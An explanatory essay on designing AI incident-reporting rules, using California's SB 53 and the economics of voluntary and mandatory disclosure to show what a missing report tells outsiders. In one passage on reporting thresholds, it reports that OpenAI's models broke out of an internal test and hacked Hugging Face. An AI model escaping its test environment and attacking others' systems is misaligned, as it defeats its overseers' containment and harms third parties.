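# Designing AI disclosure rules so that a missing report tells outsiders something

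## What a missing report can mean

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Companies write some of these reports for regulators, and journalists and volunteers collect others in public databases. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such reporting systems, and a few governments now require something similar for AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents", a short list of serious events defined in the law.

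Silence here means the absence of a public report for a period or an event, whatever the cause. If a year passes in silence, outsiders can't tell why. It could be very good news, or it could mean that nobody was looking, that the government has a report it hasn't published, or that a company broke the law.

Even lawmakers and researchers have trouble telling what a missing report means. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the state's public tracker of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as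 the first due date and lists none filed so far. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. Where a company had disclosed no matching risk, the researchers could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left a real cost undisclosed.

### Five causes of silence

A missing report often means that nothing happened, but outsiders can't tell that from its absence alone. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) list treating missing data as an absence of harm among four basic problems with raw incident counts. For a case study, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that contributors fill mostly from news stories, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.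 They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few described a whole pattern rather than a single case, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The two entries for 2024 therefore don't show that only two such conversations took place that year.

A report can also be missing because nobody detected the incident, so a company that stays silent may still be honest. Developers run automated monitors over their systems, but these miss a good deal. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only the incidents that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many everyone missed. Slow and scattered harms are the hardest to see.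 Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No claimant has the money to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

A third possibility is that the reporting duty did not cover the event or the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A state official told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to publish. The company would have broken no reporting rule by staying silent. The EU's AI Act has a gap too. Sidhu and colleagues note that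 its definition of a "serious incident" requires harm that has already occurred, so it leaves out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

A missing report may also mean that the rules don't cover the company, just as they don't cover some events, and what they cover can change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make well. Eight days later, the Governor of California's office recommended wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, a year without reports in 2028 will mean something different from one in 2026, because the reporting rules will be broader.

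In the case of non-publication, the company has filed a report with an authority, but the public does not see it. California works this way by design. Developers submit their reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) explained that legislators and the governor may receive the contents, possibly with redactions. A gag order on the company would leave the public in much the same position.

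There are decent reasons for keeping reports private. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points out that companies under-report when they fear exposing their intellectual property, so a promise of confidentiality may bring in reports that companies would otherwise never file. But outsiders cannot analyse incidents they cannot read about, or hold developers to account for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) raises this objection to reports that stay inside the companies. The objection is somewhat weaker for reports that stay inside a government office, because at least one outsider has read them.

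The last possibility is non-compliance, where a company was required to file a report and did not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as adverse reactions to vaccines. Some of those who fail to file are hiding something, while others forgot or interpreted the rule narrowly.

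The public may see no report because the regulator keeps it confidential (non-publication) or because the company never filed one (non-compliance). Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, but they leave the regulator in nearly opposite positions. When it holds a confidential report, the company has done its duty and officials can act, whereas when the company never files, officials know no more than the public does. A legislature can fix non-publication by changing what the regulator releases, while a prosecutor deals with non-compliance by pursuing the company. Confusing the two casts undeserved suspicion on developers that obey the law, and it can let a developer that filed nothing use confidentiality as an excuse.

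### What silence is worth, in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an outsider should learn from silence. List every way in which silence could have come about, with the chance of each. Add up the chances of those that involve an incident, and divide by the chance of silence overall:

P(incident, given silence) = P(incident and silence) ÷ P(silence)

Suppose that in a given year a company has a 20% chance of an incident that the law would require it to report, an 80% chance of detecting such an incident, and a 75% chance of reporting one it has detected. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any real company or law. There are four possible outcomes.

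| What happened | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 1 − 0.20 | 80% |
| Incident, not detected | 0.20 × 0.20 | 4% |
| Incident detected, no report filed | 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 | 4% |
| Incident detected, report filed | 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.75 | 12% |

If the authority never publishes any report, the public sees no report in any of the four cases. The estimate stays at 20%, so the absence of reports is no reason to feel reassured. Even if the company filed every report it owed, outsiders would have no way to know.

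If the authority publishes every report it receives, a missing report rules out the last row of the table. The remaining rows add up to 88%, of which 8 percentage points involve an incident, so the estimated chance of an incident falls by more than half, to 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 9.1%. Half of that 9.1% comes from incidents the company never detected and half from incidents it concealed, and outsiders can't tell which from the missing report. If companies reported every incident they detected, the estimate would fall only to 4.8%, because they can't report incidents they don't know about.

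Suppose the rule also requires a nil return, a signed statement that there was nothing to report for a fixed period. Each year, every company must then file either an incident report or a nil return. Companies that believe they had nothing to report, including those with undetected incidents, make up 84% of cases. If 5% of them forget to file, they account for missing returns in 4.2% of cases. If half of the concealers sign a false nil return and half file nothing, the silent half adds another 2%. The chance of a missing return is therefore 6.2%, and the chance that a missing return means concealment is 0.020 ÷ 0.062, or 32%.

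Without the nil return, there was only a 4.5% chance that a silent company was concealing an incident. When a required nil return is missing, the chance is seven times as high. That isn't proof, since about two in three missing returns come from somebody who forgot, but it is ample reason for a regulator to contact the company. The public learns much less from a signed return. A company that has signed still has a 7.1% chance of having had an incident, not far below the 9.1% for a silent company when there was no nil return, because nearly all companies with undetected incidents still sign, and some others sign falsely.

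This result depends heavily on how often those with nothing to hide forget to file. If only 1% of them forget, there is a 70% chance that a missing report means concealment. If 20% forget, the chance drops to 11%. Reminders and firm deadlines can therefore make a missing report more informative by reducing forgetting.

The example also treats the companies' behaviour as fixed, but it would change. A company that expects outsiders to think badly of silence has a reason to disclose. This leads to what economists call unraveling, in which the companies with the most favourable information disclose first, those still silent look worse, and they disclose in turn.

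### The five tests

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine industries and identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system, including who reports, whether the law requires them to, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. These are the right questions for getting good reports, but none concerns what an outsider can conclude when no report comes. Five narrower questions matter for that purpose.

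1. Does the public know who owes a report?
2. Must a company declare an uneventful period?
3. Is the fact of filing public even when the content is secret?
4. Does anyone else report the same events?
5. Does anyone punish a false "nothing happened"?

Outsiders need to know who owes a report even when the authority publishes everything. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a given company has to report, and companies without that duty never do. A missing report then lowers their estimate of the chance of an incident from 20% to 14.9%. If they knew the company had to report, the estimate would fall to 9.1%. A register, meaning a public list of who owes a report, removes the doubt. California's tracker of agency reports is a small working example, though it covers state offices and not developers. It lists the office, the due date and the filing date, so if the filing date is still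 blank on 2 January 2027, any reader will know which office is late and with which report.

Declaring an uneventful period is the nil return. Without it a clean year and a concealed incident leave the same trace, namely none.

Of the five, publishing the fact of filing requires the least from a nervous company. An authority could announce that a named developer filed a report in March and release nothing else. In the worked example, a reader who finds a blank entry would still lower the estimate to 9.1%, as with full publication, because the inference depends only on whether a report exists. This wouldn't help people who want to learn from the incident. Anonymised yearly summaries, expected from California in 2027 according to the National Law Review, may show readers what kinds of thing went wrong, but not which companies filed no report.

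A second reporter can reveal incidents that the company never detected, which no duty on the company can bring out. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of the collisions reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. In the example above, an independent source that caught half of what the company missed or hid would cut the 9.1% to 4.8%. For AI, the second reporter has sometimes been the press. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website in May 2026, which the company had not disclosed. Employees could also fill this role, but only to a limited extent. LawAI's *Whistleblower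 Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, well above most of what an engineer might notice going wrong.

Nil returns work only if false ones are punished. Otherwise, every company hiding an incident will sign one. A missing return then suggests only that the company forgot to file, and a signed return leaves a 9.3% chance of an incident, slightly higher than the chance after silence under a rule without nil returns. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. CalMatters puts the law's revenue threshold at $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law targets. Whether that deters a company depends mostly on its chance of getting caught, which depends on whether anyone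 outside the company can report the incident.

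## Why silence should be bad news, and when it is not

Unraveling doesn't require a law or a fine. The theory comes from a few papers, published between 1978 and 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who don't.

*A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) considers a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they pay every seller for average quality. Sellers of better products do badly at that price and may leave. If they can get their quality certified instead, certification "unravels from the top down", starting with the sellers of the best products.

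### Five scores

Suppose every AI developer has a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with equal numbers at each score. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) used the same scale in a laboratory game. Each developer can publish its true score or publish nothing, and it wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. Outsiders believe any published score, and they assume a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers.

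| Scores still silent | What outsiders assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At first, outsiders assume every developer scores a 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 publish to show that they score higher. Those with a 3 lose nothing by staying silent at first, but once the higher scorers have published, outsiders assume the silent developers score a 2, so those with a 3 publish too. Developers with a 2 then publish because outsiders would otherwise give them a 1.5. Those with a 1 can't gain by publishing, but outsiders can now infer their score from their silence.

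A finer scale of quality only adds steps. Jiang's *Communication games between managers and market* shows that when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the assumed value of a silent firm falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and on towards zero.

Buyers can reach this conclusion without going through these rounds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gets there in one step, using the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold from zero to a hundred apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they should expect an empty box. Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller, and the argument holds even for a monopolist with a new product, the seller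 Grossman thought had the most to gain from misleading people.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who picks which facts to show a customer. The customer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Grossman wanted to know what a law that forces sellers to disclose would add to a law against lying. On these assumptions it would tell buyers nothing new. The case for a reporting rule therefore depends on which of the assumptions fail. There are four:

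- Outsiders can verify whatever a developer publishes.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Everyone knows that the developer has the information.
- Outsiders are sceptical of silence, and they agree with the developer about which results are good.

Georgiadis warns in the lecture notes *Information Disclosure* that the result "relies heavily on rather strong assumptions". All four assumptions look doubtful for AI safety tests.

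### Claims that outsiders can't check

Grossman imagines a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't check this, and explaining the evidence to them would take years of medical training. A bad doctor can make the same claim, so patients learn nothing about a doctor's skill from whether he makes it or stays silent.

Many safety results are hard for outsiders to check. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs the same version of the model and the same questions, and the developer may have good reasons to keep both private.

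Incidents are harder still. A developer with no incidents all year has the best possible news, so it should be the first to disclose, but it would have to prove that nothing happened. Milgrom assumes that the customer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he acknowledges that this is an extreme version of the assumption that people can check reports. It does little harm with a single test score, because a developer that publishes the score has left nothing out. But with incidents the assumption fails badly, because clean developers can't set themselves apart from those with something to hide, so unraveling never starts. A nil return gets round this, because the threat of punishment for a false return replaces the missing proof.

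Grossman offers a different solution, in which sellers guarantee something that buyers can observe later. A buyer can't judge how well a factory built a car but can tell when it breaks down. Sellers can therefore promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers should suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers for a defined kind of harm. That might work for small, visible harms, but it works much less well when nobody traces the harm to the model or when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. Grossman's basic case also leaves out buyers who affect the risk themselves, as people who misuse an AI system do.

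Outside evaluators will sometimes get a result wrong, so they provide only a partial check. Theorists have disagreed about whether that is enough. According to *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification*, De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certificates prevent unraveling. The paper argues in reply that good and bad sellers can still separate completely once the model includes buyers' decisions about whether to buy.

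### Trade secrets and other costs

Even if outsiders can verify everything, publishing might require a developer to pay for an audit or reveal something about its methods that rivals could copy. Verrecchia added such disclosure costs to the theory in 1983, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the condition that follows.

Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs a fixed amount c, in the same units. Developers above some threshold T publish and the rest stay silent. Silent developers then have an average quality of T/2, and that is what outsiders assume about each of them. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with T − c, and silence, which leaves it with T/2:

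T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

With a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, and the lowest fifth of developers stay silent. A developer at 0.2 that publishes keeps 0.1 after the cost, the same value outsiders would give it if it stayed silent. With a cost of 0.25, half of all developers stay silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders estimate 0.5 for every developer, the same estimate they started with.

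At a cost of 0.1, silence is still bad news, and outsiders who know the cost can estimate how bad. But they can't tell a developer at 0.19 from one at 0.01. This matters more for safety than for apples, because a regulator mostly wants to know which weak developers are dangerous.

The cost of publishing can also fall. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the original paper, suggests that some companies may report their accounts late because secrets lose value with time, which lowers the cost of publishing and therefore the threshold. If the cost of publishing a safety test falls from 0.1 to 0.05 once a newer model is out, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and developers with results between those thresholds then publish. On this account, late reports come from developers with weaker results than those who published at once, while developers with the weakest results still publish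 nothing.

Better tests also encourage disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's, in which more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does the firm more damage. A firm can more easily withhold the results of a crude test that everyone discounts.

Developers as a group have a reason to dislike disclosure. Smith points out that it can't raise the average price of firms, because outsiders' estimates must average out to the truth whether or not firms disclose. In the example, four-fifths of developers pay 0.1 each to publish, an average of 0.08 across the industry, and the industry's average reputation is still 0.5. Each developer publishes to avoid looking worse than it is, but as a group they would save money by agreeing never to publish. Society might well want the information anyway, so an industry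 norm of silence isn't evidence that disclosure is useless.

Trade secrets can even hide good news. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a rival or another party is more likely to harm a firm that reveals very favourable information. In some of the model's outcomes, the firm publishes only middling results. A developer with an unusually effective safety method might stay silent for this reason, and outsiders who assumed the worst would be wrong.

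### Tests that may never have been run

Firms also keep quiet about information that is no use to rivals. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave forecasts of annual earnings as an example. Dye argued that outsiders don't know whether the firm has any information, so a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

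For safety tests, the firm without information is a developer that never ran the test, or ran it and got no usable result. For incidents, it is a developer whose monitoring failed to detect the incident. Neither developer can easily prove that it lacks the information.

The threshold follows from the same kind of reasoning as before. Let p be the chance that a developer has no result. Publishing is free again. Developers without a result are silent whatever their quality, so they average 1/2. Developers with a result stay silent only below the threshold T, which is a share (1 − p)T of all developers, and these average T/2. Outsiders can't separate the two groups and assign every silent developer the average of both. At the threshold a developer is indifferent, so T must equal that average:

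T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)T]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If developers have a result 80% of the time, p is 0.2 and the threshold is about 0.31. If they have one half the time, the threshold rises to about 0.41. The share of developers that stay silent equals √p, which is far larger than p when p is small.

| Chance of having no result | Threshold | Share of developers silent | Share of the silent who are withholding |
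|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

In the top row, only one developer in a hundred has an honest reason for silence, yet ten in a hundred are silent, and nine of those are withholding a poor result. In the bottom row, most silent developers have an honest reason, and outsiders should mark them down only from 0.5 to 0.41. Outsiders interpreting a missing test result should therefore first ask how common it is for developers not to run that test.

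Many tests end in a pass or a fail, and Georgiadis works through a version with two levels of quality. Suppose that 80% of models would pass some test and 80% of developers run it, whether or not their model would pass. Developers whose models pass publish the result. The silent developers are the 20% that didn't test and the 16% that tested and failed. Untested models that would have passed account for 16 of those 36 percentage points, so a silent developer's model has a 44% chance of being good enough to pass. If outsiders knew that the developer had run the test, the chance would be zero. A developer's statement that it ran the test, even without the result, would therefore restore unraveling if outsiders could trust it.

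The calculation assumes that the decision to test is unrelated to the likely result, but a developer that expects to fail has a reason not to test.

Outside information can lead a developer to publish a result it had withheld. Jung and Kwon suggest that managers reveal their earlier withholding when investors learn bad news elsewhere and the managers then release figures that are less bad than investors feared. In the example with p at 0.2, a developer with a result of 0.25 stays silent because outsiders assume 0.31. Suppose a newspaper reports a serious failure and the assumed value drops to 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing its 0.25. If outsiders learn that the test predates the story, they can tell that the developer had withheld the result.

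These explanations call for different remedies. Smith's rule of thumb is that costs are the likelier explanation when managers clearly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file. Doubt about whether the information exists fits better when results arrive at unknown times and rivals pose little threat, as with some drug trials. Either could explain a missing safety test result. If a developer has announced that it tests every model before release, costs are the likelier reason, and a confidential filing or a redacted summary might bring the result out. If outsiders don't know which tests took place, redaction won't help, and they need a list of the tests.

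### Costs that outsiders can't see

In both models, developers never publish results below a certain threshold, so outsiders should never see a very bad result from a developer that was free to hide it. In financial markets, though, firms often volunteer bad news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain this by assuming that each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which it knows but outsiders don't.

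The older models are special cases of this framework. If every firm has the same disclosure cost, it reduces to Verrecchia's model. If each firm's cost is either zero or infinite, it becomes the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, because a firm with no information stays silent, just as a firm with an infinite cost does. In every case, a firm publishes when its quality minus its cost is at least the value outsiders assign to a silent firm.

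Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of them can publish for free, the other half face a cost of 0.3 on the same scale, and outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. Outsiders should then value a silent developer at about 0.21. Developers with no cost publish if their quality is above that, while those with the cost publish only if it is above about 0.51. One developer may therefore publish a quality of 0.25 while another withholds a quality of 0.50. About 36% of developers stay silent, compared with 30% if all of them faced the average cost of 0.15. Bertomeu and colleagues prove a version of this result, that more uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure when costs are low on average or already very uncertain.

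A firm may also benefit from the act of disclosing. It may expect a lawsuit if it hides bad news, or, as Smith notes, it may want a reputation for being forthcoming. Such a firm gains from publishing even a result that makes it look worse than silence would.

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated how much disclosure costs vary in practice, using 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. They measured each forecast against what analysts had expected, in standard deviations of the actual surprises. The average forecast was 0.21 above expectations, so firms leaned towards good news, but forecasts covered the whole range. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. If costs follow a bell curve, as the researchers assumed, about a third of the observations had a negative cost.

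Because these costs varied so much, investors could learn very little from silence. The estimates imply that a firm had about a 30% chance of having issued a forecast if its earnings came in one standard deviation below expectations, and a 38% chance if they came in one standard deviation above. Investors should therefore have marked a silent firm down by only 0.11 standard deviations.

These figures come from earnings forecasts, and nobody has comparable ones for safety tests. They also depend on the assumption that a firm's cost of disclosing is unrelated to its news. The paper shows that without this assumption, the data are not enough to determine the size of the costs. The assumption looks weak for AI, because a test that reveals how to make a model misbehave is both bad news and risky to publish.

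That link between cost and quality can decide whether unraveling happens. In the earlier example, a flat cost of 0.1 left the lowest fifth silent. If publishing instead costs each developer a fifth of its quality, the average cost is still 0.1, but everyone publishes. Whatever value P outsiders assign to silence, developers with a quality above 1.25P publish. The silent ones then average only 0.625P, so outsiders must lower their estimate, and they must keep lowering it until it reaches zero. Bertomeu and colleagues give the general condition that full disclosure is possible as long as no firm's cost exceeds the value that disclosure would establish, which a flat cost breaks for the weakest developers.

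Developers who mainly fear that rivals will copy their best methods face the harmless kind of disclosure cost, which is highest when results are good. Lawsuits and security risks weigh most on developers with bad results. If only developers in the lower half of results faced the cost of 0.1, the same lowest fifth would still stay silent.

Very bad results at some firms make silence more damaging for the others. Bertomeu and colleagues describe a case where extreme results are more common than under a bell curve. For any firm in the lower half, the firms below it are on average exactly one unit worse. A borderline firm that stays silent is grouped with them, so it will disclose if disclosure costs less than one unit. At any such cost, no group of firms will stay silent. Similarly, if outsiders believe that some silent AI developers are hiding disasters, a developer with merely mediocre results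 has a strong reason to publish them. I would not rely on this too heavily for AI, because it depends on outsiders holding that belief.

### An audience that reads silence differently

The theory also depends on how outsiders interpret silence, and more than one interpretation can be consistent with the facts. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, with a single fixed cost and a mixture of two kinds of firm, outsiders could value silence at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Each value is correct if everyone expects it, because it determines which firms stay silent. Firms prefer the highest. Smith shows that no firm does worse when outsiders value silence more highly, and some do better.

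Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the more charitable reading of silence should prevail. If a silent firm proposed this reading to investors, all the firms that benefit from it, and no others, would join in, so investors who accepted it would be right. By this reasoning, full disclosure gives way to partial silence whenever both outcomes are possible. Developers who tell the public that silence is normal in their industry are in effect making such a proposal.

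Readers' limited attention also gives developers a reason to leave out decent results. Milgrom considers a customer who can take in only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the customer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, with independent scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishes its best three, the lowest of which is 0.8. Readers should expect the other seven to average 0.4 rather than zero, because the developer would have left out decent results as well as terrible ones.

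Outsiders may disagree about whether a high score is good. A high score on a test of finding software flaws would please a company that wants to secure its own systems but worry a regulator concerned about attackers. A developer that answers to both has no single best result to publish first, and neither audience can safely assume that an unreported score is the worst one.

Jin and colleagues collect several more reasons for silence from earlier theory. The best firms may keep quiet to set themselves apart from middling ones that are eager to disclose. A firm with good news may also hold back because publishing now would make a later silence harder to explain. For example, a developer that releases full test results for one model invites questions if it releases none for the next, so a cautious developer might never release any. All of these theories may also assume that audiences reason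 better than they do. In Jin and colleagues' own experiment, which had none of these complications, people were still not sceptical enough of silence.

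## How a legal duty changes what silence means

Firms can still stay silent when a law requires them to disclose. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms under such a duty weigh the costs and benefits of obeying it. To interpret silence under a reporting law, outsiders therefore need to know when a firm gains more by breaking the law than by obeying it.

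### When concealment pays

Suppose a developer knows of an incident that it must report. Reporting would cost it an amount C in lost customers, lawsuits and trouble with regulators. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that somebody finds out, and then it pays a fine F. A developer that cares only about money conceals the incident when

C > q × F

With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $500,000. The developer reports any incident that would cost less than that to disclose and conceals the rest. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the expected fine drops to $100,000, and the developer conceals an incident that would cost $300,000 to disclose, which it would have reported at 50%. The worst incidents probably cost the most to disclose, so a fixed fine is least likely to get those reported.

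Detection usually makes the incident public, so anyone caught concealing it pays C as well as the fine. Concealing it then costs less on average than disclosing it when C > q(C + F), or C > qF ÷ (1 − q). This raises the two thresholds to $1 million and about $111,000.

In this version, raising the chance of detection works better than raising the fine. Starting from a 10% chance and a $1 million fine, doubling the fine raises the threshold to $222,000, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to $250,000. Starting from a 40% chance, doubling the fine raises the threshold to $1.3 million, and doubling the chance raises it to $4 million. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, reach the same ranking in a model where the penalty is a multiple of what the firm gained by its silence. A firm that gets caught loses the gain and pays the penalty, so concealment is profitable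 whenever the chance of detection is below 1 ÷ (1 + the multiple). A penalty equal to the gain is enough if the chance of detection is at least 50%. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the gain.

### Hiding among the innocent

How much a developer loses by disclosing a bad result depends partly on what outsiders would assume if it stayed silent. In the earlier example, where one developer in five has no test result, outsiders assumed a silent developer had a quality of 0.31. If the law requires developers to publish every result they have, and outsiders believe that everyone obeys, they will conclude that a silent developer has no result, as consumers do in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). They will then assume it has the average quality of 0.5. Their trust in the law nearly doubles what a developer gains by hiding a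 result of 0.1, from 0.21 under voluntary disclosure to 0.4.

The same thing happens with incidents. In the first section's example, if only one company concealed an incident, it would benefit from the 4.8% estimate that resulted from the other companies' honest reporting.

Franke and Simons study a duty that covers only bad news, as incident-reporting laws do. The worst firms comply because they are the most likely to be caught. Firms just below the legal threshold conceal their results, those just above it stay silent lawfully, and the best firms publish by choice. Stricter enforcement leaves fewer bad firms in the silent group, so outsiders think better of firms that stay silent, and some firms that used to publish voluntarily stop. In the example, a perfectly enforced duty to publish results below 0.2 would raise outsiders' estimate of a silent developer's result from 0.31 to 0.41, so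 a developer with a result of 0.35 would no longer publish. In the numerical version of their model, stricter enforcement left more firms silent after inspections but made outsiders' estimates more accurate on average, so a rise in silence after a new law isn't evidence that the law has failed.

Higher penalties can increase concealment. In Dye's *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), a seller caught withholding information pays damages to the buyer. Buyers will therefore pay a silent seller more than they would without the possible claim for damages, which makes silence more attractive. If sellers have information 80% of the time, solving Dye's equation shows that informed sellers withhold it 26% of the time when there are no damages and 33% of the time when they face a 50% chance of paying damages equal to the buyer's overpayment.

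This effect depends on who receives the money. A fine paid to the state gives customers no reason to pay more, so the effect matters more for lawsuits than for civil penalties. It also holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) responds to Dye with a model of court settlements in which greater liability does encourage disclosure.

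### When no news becomes good news

Under voluntary disclosure, silence lowers a firm's reputation. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) shows how the risk of a lawsuit can make silence raise it instead. In the paper's model, a firm starts out sound and may later develop a problem, which its manager sees at once. Disclosing the problem harms only the firm's reputation, but proving that the firm is still sound is expensive. If the manager hides the problem, outside news may expose it and bring a penalty.

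Suppose sound developers acquire a permanent flaw at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the press exposes hidden flaws at a rate of 0.5 a year. Suppose also that a perfect reputation is worth 1 a year and the penalty for hiding a flaw is 1.2. The expected penalty for hiding a flaw is then 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6 a year.

At first, everyone knows the developer is sound. As silent months pass, outsiders become less confident, because a flaw may have appeared. After about 1.8 years, their confidence that the developer is sound has dropped to 60%, and a flawed developer gains only as much from its reputation as it loses by hiding the flaw. From then on, flawed developers disclose at random times. If all of them disclosed at once, outsiders would take continued silence as proof of soundness, confidence would jump, and flawed developers would again do better by hiding. In equilibrium they disclose at a rate of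 0.5 a year, which is just enough to hold confidence in the silent developers at 60%.

Sound developers no longer pay to prove themselves, because their silence is already some evidence that they are sound. Without the penalty, they would eventually have to provide the expensive proof, and outsiders would then assume that anyone still silent was flawed. Even with the penalty, a silent developer in this example has a 40% chance of being flawed. Silence would prove soundness only if developers lost at least as much by hiding a flaw as they gained from a perfect reputation, which here requires a penalty of 2 or more.

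Even a very large penalty can't end concealment if detection depends on people who investigate for a reward. Marinovic and Varas model a whistle-blower who starts looking only when the chance of finding something justifies the cost. If an investigation costs a tenth of the reward, the whistle-blower waits until there is a 10% chance that the firm is hiding something. If concealment stopped, nobody would investigate, and firms would again benefit from hiding things, so some concealment must continue.

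In the model, managers notice every problem immediately and outside news is never wrong. The first assumption fits AI developers poorly because their monitors miss incidents, and a reporting duty can give developers a reason not to improve those monitors.

### The advantage of not looking

A duty to disclose test results doesn't apply to a developer that hasn't tested its model. Georgiadis's lecture notes *Module 13* include a simple case from Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), and the same reasoning applies to the earlier pass-or-fail test, which 80% of models would pass. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0, and everyone obeys the duty, a developer that tests its model has an 80% chance of getting 1 and a 20% chance of getting 0, an average of 0.8. If it doesn't test, outsiders assume its model is average, which is also worth 0.8. The developer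 gains nothing on average by testing, so even a cheap test isn't worth running.

When disclosure is voluntary and 80% of developers test, outsiders value a silent developer at 0.44. A developer that tests can publish a pass and withhold a fail, which gives it an average value of 0.89, so it would pay up to 0.44 for the test. Polinsky and Shavell cite Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) as having examined the case where testing is free. In this example, free testing would lead every developer to test under voluntary disclosure, and silence would reveal a failure. Under the duty to disclose, developers would have no reason to test even for free, and any dislike of risk would lead them not to.

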